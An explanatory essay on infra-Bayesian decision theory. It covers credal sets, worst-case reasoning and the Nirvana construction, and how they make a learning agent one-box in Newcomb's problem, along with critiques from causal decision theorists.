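# Infra-Bayesian pseudocausal beliefs and Newcomb-like predictors

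## Newcomb's problem, Bayesian learners and sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI safety), and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020. A standard Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution over what may happen and chooses whatever does best on average. Infra-Bayesianism replaces that distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent chooses whatever does best under the least favourable one.

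The theory applies to a family of puzzles about prediction, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem. In it, a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it expects an agent to do, and an agent who takes only that box ends up with more than one who also takes a second box. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes only the one box. It chooses this by calculating over its set of distributions, without assuming that its choice causes the box to be full. Unmodified, the calculation works only for problems that meet a condition Kosoy and Appel named pseudocausality, which roughly means that what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero cannot affect what happens to it.

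### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers know it through Robert Nozick. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) asks readers to imagine a being that has often predicted other people's choices correctly and has never, as far as they know, been wrong about the readers' own. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives the usual stakes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the being has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

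| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The second row is better by $1,000 in either column. The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that the contents are fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

The rival argument is based on expected money. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates it for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking both boxes yields 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, while taking only the opaque box yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. With these stakes, the two options break even at an accuracy of 50.05 per cent, so taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

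The two arguments use different probabilities. Expected utility calculations weight outcomes by probabilities that depend on the act, and causal decision theory is defined by taking this dependence to be causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Taking one box does not cause money to appear, so a causal decision theorist takes both. An evidential decision theorist considers what each act is evidence for. Choosing one box is evidence that the million is there, as Gelb (2025) explains in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, so the evidential theorist takes one.

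Kosoy is not satisfied with either rule. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she pointed out that evidential decision theory succeeds here but fails when a predictor attempts blackmail, and that both rules fail in another puzzle, counterfactual mugging. A third approach, updateless decision theory, selects the whole plan that is best when judged in advance. It was meant to succeed in all of these cases, but she thought nobody had fully formalized it.

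### Policies, environments and priors

Kosoy approaches the problem through a learner that has to work out the rules from experience. The learner alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation, and the record so far is its history. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the learner takes after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over environments, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that gave high probability to what it has seen.

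An environment receives the agent's actions one at a time, as the agent performs them. It does not receive the agent's policy, which also specifies what the agent would have done after other histories. A predictor that reads the policy needs this information. Gelb therefore defines a "Newcombian problem" as a function that takes a policy and a string of past observations and returns a distribution over the next observation. A more descriptive name is "policy-dependent environment".

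A learner that considers only ordinary environments always calculates that two-boxing is better. Suppose it models the opaque box as full with some fixed probability p. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. Uncertainty about p does not change this, because a prior over values of p only replaces p with its average. Experience does not help either. A learner that keeps two-boxing against a good predictor finds the opaque box empty every time and lowers its estimate of p towards zero, but still calculates that two-boxing is better by $1,000. It earns $1,000 a round, when a policy of one-boxing would have earned a million.

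An ordinary environment can still give the right payoffs, because it may respond to the latest action by paying a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. But under this hypothesis, the box is in effect filled after the agent acts, in response to the action, and this works only because the agent sees the contents after acting. If the agent sees the contents first, and what it sees depends on what it would go on to do, no ordinary environment reproduces the problem for every policy.

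### What value-based learners settle on

The standard result about ordinary learners in such problems comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies decision processes in which rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. Its motivating example is a cautious self-driving car. Caution prevents accidents on any given day, but once other drivers know that the car is always cautious, they cut it off. The paper considers value-based learners. Such a learner estimates how much reward each action brings in each state, updates the estimates as rewards come in, and chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

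In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the agent's randomisation. The policy takes one box with probability x, which is also the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing then earns 10x on average, and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. The policy earns x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x on average. The best policy therefore always takes one box and earns 10, although two-boxing looks better by 5 at every value of x.

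A value-based learner responds to that gap of 5. Suppose it starts out mostly one-boxing. The box is usually full, so its occasional two-boxing yields about 15, compared with the usual 10 for one-boxing. Its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing, and it starts to two-box more often. As x falls, the predictor fills the box less often, and both estimates fall together while the gap stays at 5. The learner ends up two-boxing for 5 a round.

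Bell and colleagues describe the end point using ratifiability, an idea from philosophy. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, attributes the idea to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem. Informally, an act is ratifiable if it is optimal if chosen. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box would gain 5 by taking both boxes. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem.

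By the theorem, any policy a learner settles on is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting, provided that the learner comes to choose the action with the highest estimated value almost always and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. Common methods such as Q-learning meet these conditions if they keep exploring forever, with suitable learning rates and rewards that vary continuously with the policy. If a learner stops exploring, the actions it still takes need only be equally good. Every policy without randomisation meets this weaker requirement, including one-boxing. A learner could therefore settle on one-boxing by luck, because its few trials of two-boxing happened to go badly, but this is hardly a solution to Newcomb's problem.

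In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose a city by flipping a fair coin. A common type of learner puts nearly all its probability on whichever action currently looks best, so it cannot keep choosing each city with equal probability. Bell and colleagues show that its policy cannot converge.

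This result is about learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such a learner usually converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers, so it can learn to one-box by trial and error over policies. Neither kind of learner has a model of why one-boxing earns more.

### Realizability

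A Bayesian learner builds models, and might do better by including the predictor among its hypotheses. The guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins which guarantees, under that assumption, that an agent that keeps to one policy will learn to correctly predict what happens under that policy.

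Without realizability, a Bayesian learner's success depends on luck. Gelb takes a learner that believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it gives another head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the "coin" in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the estimate approaches one half, which is a tolerable approximation even though the learner is wrong about the mechanism. Suppose instead that the runs double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After these fifteen flips the learner has seen ten tails and gives another tail a probability of 11/17, about 65 per cent, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of close to two thirds to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and each mistake lasts twice as long as the one before.

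A predictor makes realizability hard to achieve in principle, for two reasons Kosoy gave on AXRP. First, an agent that is told what it is about to do may do the opposite, so a complete model of itself leads it into a loop. Second, an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent does, and the agent is too big to fit inside any of them. Gelb applies this to Omega, the usual name for the predictor in these puzzles, and an agent called Bob. If Omega contains a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot contain a perfect model of Omega, because he would then contain a perfect model of himself. Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb's problem as one instance of non-realizability.

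A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted whether a learner needs to simulate what it learns about. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions is labeling networks: one that gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, or one that gives the size of the largest group with no links. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general. But if the learner can choose its own test, it can submit a network of n points with every link present, which the first function labels n and the second labels 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the world at large, but the example does show that something too complex to simulate can still be learnable. The case for infra-Bayesianism requires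 only that realizability fails.

The rule that agents cannot model one another exactly has a known exception. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles, a mathematical construction that allows idealised agents to have hypotheses containing other agents of the same kind, and proves that these agents' predictions of one another are consistent. In the 2021 interview, Kosoy had called the reflective oracle approach fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on the type of oracle and prior.

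A reader of the explanatory post *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't keep Bayesian beliefs and change only the decision rule, say to updateless decision theory. The main reason given in reply was realizability. A better decision rule still needs beliefs, and a learner facing a predictor it cannot model has no single distribution it has good reason to trust.

### Credal sets and the worst case

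Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits. It knows that the bits in even positions come from a fair coin, but it knows nothing about the bits in odd positions, which may be constant, random, or chosen by an adversary. Before each bit, the agent may place a bet that wins $1.10 if correct and loses $1 if not.

A bet on an even bit is worth 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents. For an odd bit, let q be the probability of a 1. A bet on 1 is then worth 2.1q − 1 dollars, from a loss of $1 at q = 0 to a gain of $1.10 at q = 1. A Bayesian must assign q a value. If a symmetric prior sets it to one half, the agent values the two bets equally, although it knows a great deal about the even bit and nothing about the odd one.

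The agent can instead keep every distribution that fits what it knows. Its belief is then the set of all distributions in which the even bits are fair coin flips, with no restriction on the odd ones. This is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so that a least favourable member exists.

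The agent scores a policy by the lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In symbols, with C for the credal set, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = min over P in C of E_P[reward under π].

Kosoy and Appel call the imagined adversary who picks the worst P "Murphy". The even bet scores 5 cents, because its expected value is the same under every distribution in the set. The odd bet scores minus $1, and declining scores zero. So the agent bets on the even bits and declines to bet on the odd ones.

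Murphy responds to the agent's whole policy, not to each bet separately. If the rules allowed bets on both 1 and 0 for the same odd bit, either bet alone would score minus $1, but the two together would win 10 cents whatever the bit is, so the agent would make both. Partial knowledge can also make a single bet worthwhile. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gave the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. If q is in that range, a bet on 0 wins with a probability of at least 0.55 and scores 15.5 cents.

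Gelb describes a small game in which this way of choosing protects an agent from a predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability one quarter. Omega asks one of the questions, and the other player may bet on the answer, at the same stakes as above, or decline. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet doesn't affect the answer or which question he gets. Under any single distribution consistent with this assumption, once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so one of the bets looks worth at least 5 cents and he takes it. He has the right answer to both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

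Bob goes wrong because what Omega asks depends on his policy, and no distribution that is independent of his policy can express that. Choosing a different prior of this kind would not help. He could avoid the problem by assuming that his bets change the answers, which is the odd causal story from the loophole above. Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian, holds the set of every distribution Bob might have picked. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which Omega asks the wrong question often enough to make her lose. Declining to bet scores zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

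### Averaging over sets

Infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst case over some of their uncertainty and average over the rest. An agent that assumed the worst case over everything it could imagine would be useless, since it can always imagine a disaster that no action prevents. As Kosoy described it on AXRP, the agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions rather than a single distribution. To value a policy, the agent finds the worst case within each set, then averages these worst cases, weighted by the prior.

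In the odd-bits example, suppose the agent has two hypotheses. The first, with a prior weight of 0.6, is that all odd bits are 1. The second, with a weight of 0.4, leaves the odd bits unrestricted. A bet on 1 is worth $1.10 under the first hypothesis and minus $1 in the worst case of the second, so its value is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 1, or 26 cents, and the agent bets. If the agent had instead merged both hypotheses into one set and minimised over it, the bet's value would have been minus $1. The weights express ordinary probabilistic belief. The second hypothesis represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for assigning any probability.

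Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, illustrate the Knightian part with two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values at every step. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and pulls the second arm. A Bayesian must first turn the intervals into a prior. A uniform prior also favours the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, but a prior concentrated on cases where the first arm is better favours the first, and the intervals don't determine which prior to use. The drawback of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution is that it stays with the second arm even if the first keeps paying more, because under this hypothesis past payouts don't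 help predict the next one.

With a prior over sets of distributions, a learner also needs only one of its sets to contain the truth. Kosoy objects that Bayesian agents are certain the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are. A credal set can describe one property the world may have, such as all its even bits being zero, and leave everything else unconstrained, so the rest may be arbitrarily complex or even uncomputable. The agent can then learn that the property holds and use it without an exact model of the rest.

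Most of these ingredients are older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues credit Isaac Levi's 1980 work with helping to establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent belief, and name Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower previsions as a standard foundation for such reasoning. The literature on robust decision processes covers worst-case planning over a set of possible transition rules. Elsewhere in learning theory, *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses credal sets to represent how a data source can vary between training and use.

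Kosoy told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability, the general name for this field, when she had the idea. She said "our main novelty" was connecting it to the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how quickly an agent that acts repeatedly learns to do well. She and Appel also generalised credal sets, because an agent that updates each distribution in such a set separately may abandon its original plan. They attach a scale factor and a constant to each distribution. The scale factor records how probable the agent's current branch was under that distribution, and the constant records the expected reward from the branches that did not happen.

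Credal sets alone do not make an agent one-box. Suppose the set contains an environment for each probability p, from 0 to 1, that the opaque box is full. Murphy picks p = 0, so one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes as the Bayesian did. Because the set allows false predictions, Murphy can leave the opaque box empty even when the agent one-boxes. Kosoy and Appel fix this by writing a definite prediction into each candidate environment and making a false prediction so good for the agent that Murphy will never choose it.

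## Why the agent takes one box when the box is opaque

### Writing the prediction into the environment

An ordinary environment does not take the agent's policy as an input, but a predictor needs that input. Kosoy and Appel describe a way around this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They start with a policy-dependent environment and fill in its policy input beforehand with a particular policy, called the hard-coded policy. The result is an ordinary environment because it now responds only to the agent's actions. They repeat this for every policy the agent might have, which gives one candidate environment per policy.

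When the box is opaque, the agent sees nothing before it chooses. If it doesn't randomise, it has only two policies, taking one box and taking both, so there are two candidates. The opaque box is full in the candidate that hard-codes one-boxing and empty in the one that hard-codes two-boxing.

The agent assigns no probabilities to the candidate environments. Instead, Murphy picks one after looking at the agent's policy. The policy can therefore affect which environment the agent is in, although neither candidate depends on the policy. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal channel, meaning that the policy has this effect without causing anything inside the environment.

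On its own, this channel only hurts the agent, because Murphy can leave the box empty when the agent one-boxes. So Kosoy and Appel add a rule that sends the agent to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of maximal or infinite reward, if it ever acts against the hard-coded policy. Murphy tries to minimize the agent's reward, so he avoids any candidate in which the agent would reach Nirvana.

| | One-boxing hard-coded, box full | Two-boxing hard-coded, box empty | Worst case |
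|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nirvana replaces the two payoffs for a wrong prediction, which are $0 and $1,001,000 in the usual payoff table. The worst case for each policy is then the candidate whose prediction is correct. In that case, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

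Murphy can't do better with a mixture, such as an environment that hard-codes each policy with probability one half. The value of a mixture is an average of the values in a row of the table, so it is never below the smallest of them.

Of the two replacements, only that of the $0 payoff for taking one box and finding it empty affects the decision. The other has no effect because, if the agent takes both boxes, Murphy already prefers paying $1,000 to paying $1,001,000. Suppose that Nirvana is worth N dollars. One-boxing is then worth the smaller of $1,000,000 and N, so the agent takes one box whenever N is more than $1,000. For the calculation to also give one-boxing its true value, N has to be at least $1,000,000. Nirvana therefore need not be infinite in this problem.

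The construction doesn't require a perfect predictor either, because the probabilities returned by the policy-dependent environment can include the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 in the candidate with one-boxing hard-coded and 0.01 in the other. The matching cells then hold $990,000 and $11,000, as in the expected-money argument. The mismatched cells still lead to Nirvana, so the agent still takes one box. The hard-coded policy is the one the predictor responds to, even when its prediction is wrong. Nirvana deters Murphy from having the predictor respond to a policy that isn't the agent's.

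When the game is repeated, a policy covers every round, and Kosoy and Appel limit how far ahead a predictor may look. They allow a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to take one box forever, because then a change of plan for round one million would change what is in the box today. Their proof that a best policy exists relies on this limit.

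### Infinite and finite Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel developed the 2020 theory mainly with Nirvana as infinite reward. They treated it as a special observation that can arrive at any time and ends the history. They also considered an alternative in which the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 in every later round.

The finite version is weaker, because an infinite reward outweighs any loss, however small the chance of receiving it. Suppose a misprediction concerns a situation that comes up once in a million games. The chance of reaching Nirvana then adds at most a millionth of the maximum value, and Murphy will accept that if the misprediction causes the agent a larger loss. The same problem arises if the agent can expose the misprediction only in the distant future, when discounting has made rewards nearly worthless.

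But an agent that could expect infinite reward would ignore everything else to pursue it, so Kosoy and Appel require that, whatever the agent's policy, Murphy has some way to keep it out of Nirvana. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because an agent never contradicts the candidate in which its own policy is hard-coded. Nirvana therefore never occurs, but the possibility of it affects which candidate Murphy chooses.

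### The same calculation with missing probability

Gelb's 2025 formalism has no Nirvana. She uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so Murphy tries to maximize the agent's expected loss. She also replaces probability distributions with contributions. A contribution assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to at most 1. If it assigns 0.6 to a full box and 0.3 to an empty one, the missing 0.1 is the probability of a logical contradiction.

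A set of contributions is a supracontribution if it is closed and convex, contains the contribution that is zero everywhere, and contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The smaller contributions are harmless, because removing probability from an outcome can only lower the expected loss and Murphy wants it high. In symbols, the expected loss under a supracontribution Θ is

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x)L(x),

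where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Any credal set becomes a supracontribution once the smaller contributions are added. Gelb describes supracontributions as fuzzy sets of distributions, because a distribution can belong to one partially. Its degree of membership is the largest number p for which the distribution, scaled down by p, is in the set.

To describe what happens over time, Gelb generalises the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in which the world moves from state to state and the agent sees only part of each state. At each step of her "fuzzy supra-POMDP", the state and action determine a supracontribution over next states, and Murphy picks a member of it using a rule that Gelb calls a copolicy.

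For a problem with a predictor, each state consists of a hard-coded policy and the observations so far. At the start there are no observations, and Murphy may choose any policy. If the agent's action agrees with the hard-coded policy, the policy-dependent environment determines the probabilities of the next observation, and the hard-coded policy carries over to the next state. If the action disagrees, the transition returns only the zero contribution, which has no probability mass. At the end of an episode, Murphy chooses a hard-coded policy afresh.

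In Newcomb's problem, write π₁ for taking one box and π₂ for taking both. Gelb gives the outcome of $1,000,000 a loss of 0 and the outcome of $1,000 a loss of 1. An agent following π₁ has a loss of 0 if Murphy hard-codes π₁, because the box is full. If Murphy hard-codes π₂, the agent's action is a contradiction, no outcome has any probability, and the expected loss is again 0. An agent following π₂ has a loss of 0 if Murphy hard-codes π₁, because of the contradiction, and a loss of 1 if Murphy hard-codes π₂. So

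loss of π₁ = max(0, 0) = 0,
loss of π₂ = max(0, 1) = 1,

and the agent takes one box.

Here the zero contribution does the work of Nirvana. To see what it is worth as a reward, define reward as 1 minus loss. The expected reward under a contribution θ is then

1 − Σ θ(x)L(x) = Σ θ(x)(1 − L(x)) + (1 − Σ θ(x)).

The first term on the right is the ordinary expected reward from the outcomes that still have probability. The second is the missing probability, which counts as if it were assigned to an outcome with a reward of 1. If all the probability is missing, the total is 1, so a contradiction is as good as the best outcome on the scale. A contradiction has infinite reward only in versions of the theory where rewards have no upper limit. In those versions, it corresponds to an empty set of possibilities, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

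This also explains why the one-boxer's two losses are equal. Gelb's scale ends at $1,000,000 because nobody in her model leaves with $1,001,000. If the scale ran from a loss of 1 for $0 to a loss of 0 for $1,001,000, one-boxing would have a loss of about 0.001 and two-boxing about 0.999. Murphy would then strictly prefer to predict the one-boxer correctly, and the agent would still take one box.

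The calculation is the same for any number of episodes if the loss is averaged over them. Gelb concludes from this that an agent with this model among its hypotheses must learn to take one box to have low regret on the model. Regret is the gap between the value the best policy could guarantee and the value the agent's policy guarantees.

### Is the answer put in by hand?

Chris Leong, in an exchange with Kosoy, objected that the trick adds nothing. He argued that assigning infinite reward to the cases in which the predictor is wrong only excludes them from the worst case, so users of the theory could cross them out directly. Leong thought the extra step created a false impression that the agent had made a substantial decision, when the result only reflected what the users had put in. He would see it differently if the infinite reward arose from the theory itself.

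For the opaque box, Leong is right that crossing out gives the same result. Striking the two mispredictions from the table leaves only $1,000,000 and $1,000 to compare. Kosoy and Appel had already shown in 2020 that one can drop Nirvana and use a belief function, which maps each policy directly to what the agent thinks possible if it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, it maps one-boxing to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. Kosoy and Appel proved that this description and the one with Nirvana can be translated into each other if the problem is pseudocausal. Kosoy also told Leong that Nirvana is unnecessary if transitions can vanish, as they do in Gelb's model.

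That reply removes the imaginary paradise but answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't explain why the vanished probability should still count as the best possible result. Appel's later reworking of the theory gives a reason, starting from two kinds of hypothesis about the world.

A third-person hypothesis describes the whole course of events, including what the agent does, so it has no input for the agent's choice. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and returns what would happen under it. An agent needs a first-person hypothesis to make a decision. The obvious way to get one from a third-person hypothesis is to update, for each policy, on events being consistent with the agent following that policy.

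When an agent updates a set of distributions, it has to decide what value to put on the probability that each distribution gave to the cases now ruled out. This choice doesn't arise with a single distribution. Appel compares two answers using a set of two distributions, which gave the observed event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Let v₁ and v₂ be the expected rewards, between 0 and 1, under these distributions once the event has happened.

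If lost probability is worth 0, the distributions are worth 0.2v₁ and 0.8v₂. Murphy will usually pick the one that gave the event a low probability, because little of its probability is left, so the agent would be guided by the hypothesis that had just predicted badly. If lost probability is worth 1, the values are 0.8 + 0.2v₁ and 0.2 + 0.8v₂. Murphy then tends to pick the distribution that gave the event a high probability, which is much more sensible. Appel also proves that this second way of updating is the same as leaving every possibility consistent with the observation unchanged and replacing every other one with a contradiction. In a theory of worst cases, a contradiction has the maximal value because it leaves Murphy nothing to choose from.

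For Newcomb's problem, the third-person hypothesis contains two courses of events. In the first, the agent takes one box and it is full, which has a reward of 1 on Gelb's scale. In the second, the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty, which has a reward of 0. Updating on one-boxing leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a contradiction worth 1, so the worst case is 1. Updating on two-boxing turns the first into a contradiction worth 1 and leaves the second at 0, so the worst case is 0. These are the same values as in the table with Nirvana, although the hypothesis does not include Nirvana.

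This is a good answer to the complaint that the reward is artificial, but it doesn't show that the agent has to use the value of 1. Appel assigns that value to the other branches when the agent updates on its own policy or action. When the agent updates on an observation, he values them by what the agent would actually get in them. His reason is that once an agent has decided, it stops caring what would have happened if it had decided otherwise. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

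Rewarding contradictions can also make an agent choose badly, as Appel shows with the cosmic ray problem. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for 0.5. A cosmic ray has a small chance of flipping the agent's decision and damaging the agent, which then gets 0. The agent is almost certain that it will go left, so if it goes right, a cosmic ray is probably the cause. An evidential decision theorist therefore avoids going right, which confirms the original expectation.

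Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent puts all of this into a single distribution, with a probability of 0.999 that it goes left normally and 0.001 that a ray sends it right. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001, or 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999, or 0.999. The agent goes right, but nearly all of that value comes from doing something it had been sure it wouldn't do. The same calculation could lead an agent to launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it never would.

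Appel's remedy is for a third-person hypothesis to leave the agent's choice open by including a separate distribution for each thing the agent might do. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent intends to go left in one distribution and right in the other, with a 0.001 chance of a ray in each. Going left is worth 0.4006 and going right is worth 0.5005, so the agent goes right. The hypothesis for Newcomb's problem already has this form, with one course of events for each policy. The rule therefore works well as long as whoever writes the hypothesis leaves the agent's choice open.

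The other half of Leong's complaint was that the agent takes one box because somebody told it that the predictor is accurate. This is still true in Appel's derivation, which starts from a hypothesis that rules out the agent taking one box and finding it empty. But the predictor's accuracy is part of the problem, so every decision theory has to be given it. A causal decision theorist also knows that the predictor is nearly always right, and still takes both boxes.

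Nirvana and crossing out by hand differ in other problems. Someone crossing out cases can remove every candidate whose hard-coded policy isn't the agent's, whereas Nirvana removes a candidate only if the agent has some chance of acting against that policy. With an opaque box, the agent always faces the choice that the predictor tried to predict, so Nirvana removes every candidate with a wrong prediction. If the predictor instead acts on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises, a candidate with a wrong prediction can remain. The pseudocausality condition excludes such problems.

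### Other agents that take one box

The opaque-box problem is a weak test of infra-Bayesianism because simpler methods also pass it. Gelb notes that her model of the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment that fills the box in response to the agent's action. A Bayesian who believed in that environment would take one box without needing Murphy, contradictions or sets of distributions.

Evidential decision theory gives the same answer by almost the same calculation. If an evidential decision theorist assigns zero probability to worlds where the predictor is wrong, the expected payoffs equal those in the worst-case column. The two methods give different answers in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to take into account a branch of events that its observations have already ruled out.

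A learner can also arrive at one-boxing without any beliefs about predictors. If the predictor always anticipates the actual choice, one-boxing earns a million and two-boxing earns a thousand every time. Any learner that records how much each action has earned, and tries both often enough, will end up taking one box. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied settled on two boxes because the predictor knew their action probabilities but not which action they would take.

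Kosoy accepts this. In her reply to Leong, she said that a classical reinforcement learner succeeds in the original Newcomb problem but fails in repeated games of the same general kind. She thinks it matters more that causal and evidential decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how its world works. She thinks the thought experiments are useful mainly for finding where learning methods fail, and that infra-Bayesianism should be judged by whether its learners succeed across a wide class of such games. Leong agreed that bringing in learning was an insight but still disagreed with her basic approach.

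### Whether one-boxing is rational

Many philosophers would say that an agent that takes one box has failed the test. But in the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem". In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), she described its behaviour in such problems as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended one act or another.

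The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His criticisms mainly concern a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but he holds that a causal decision theorist also takes both boxes in the original. In his view, Newcomb's problem is one of the situations in which being irrational leaves you better off.

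A causal decision theorist can use the dominance argument to object to the table with Nirvana. The infra-Bayesian agent compares $1,000,000 from the column where the box is full with $1,000 from the column where it is empty, but the box is already either full or empty when the agent acts, so only one column describes its situation. This is hard to see in the table because Nirvana replaces the two payoffs that the dominance argument needs.

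Infra-Bayesianism evaluates whole policies. Gelb defines a policy as optimal for a policy-dependent environment if it has the lowest expected loss when the environment responds to that policy. By this definition, one-boxing has a loss of 0 and two-boxing a loss of 1, without any reference to Murphy. The infra-Bayesian calculation shows that an agent reasoning from a set of ordinary environments reaches the same optimum. It can't show that this optimum is the right goal, because that assumption is built into the definition. Someone who thinks rationality means choosing the best act in one's current situation will accept the mathematics and still take both boxes.

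Schwarz is willing to consider the policy-level standard, which he describes as the question facing an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. He agrees that it makes sense to count how an agent's dispositions affect the situations it gets into. But he denies that this settles the matter in favour of functional decision theory, because the best design depends on the environment. If somebody set out to punish agents that use functional decision theory and reward those that use causal decision theory, a sensible engineer would build the causal kind.

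Gelb's definition partly rules out this move. Her policy-dependent environments respond to an agent's policy but not to the reasoning that produced it. An environment can punish taking one box, but then taking one box is a bad policy there, and an infra-Bayesian who knows this will avoid it. The definition can't describe an environment that punishes agents for being infra-Bayesian, whatever they do. This restriction seems reasonable for a theory of how to choose policies, but it leaves the theory unable to help an engineer who expects to meet such an environment.

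Another of Schwarz's objections has less force here. Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one, and Schwarz points out that nobody has a good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need one, because its belief function specifies what may happen under every policy, including those it will not choose. It can therefore compare policies without supposing anything impossible. But somebody has to supply the belief function, or the agent has to learn it.

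Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. It would cooperate in many of the situations where functional decision theory claims an advantage, because cooperating would serve its own goals. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because he thinks such situations practically never arise. If he is right, building this agent gives up very little, and the practical case for infra-Bayesianism has to rest on the broader failure of realizability.

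## Counterfactual mugging and the rule for updating

In counterfactual mugging, unlike in the opaque-box problem, the agent observes something before it acts, so it must decide whether the observation should change its plan. In Gelb's version, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100, and the agent can pay or refuse. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

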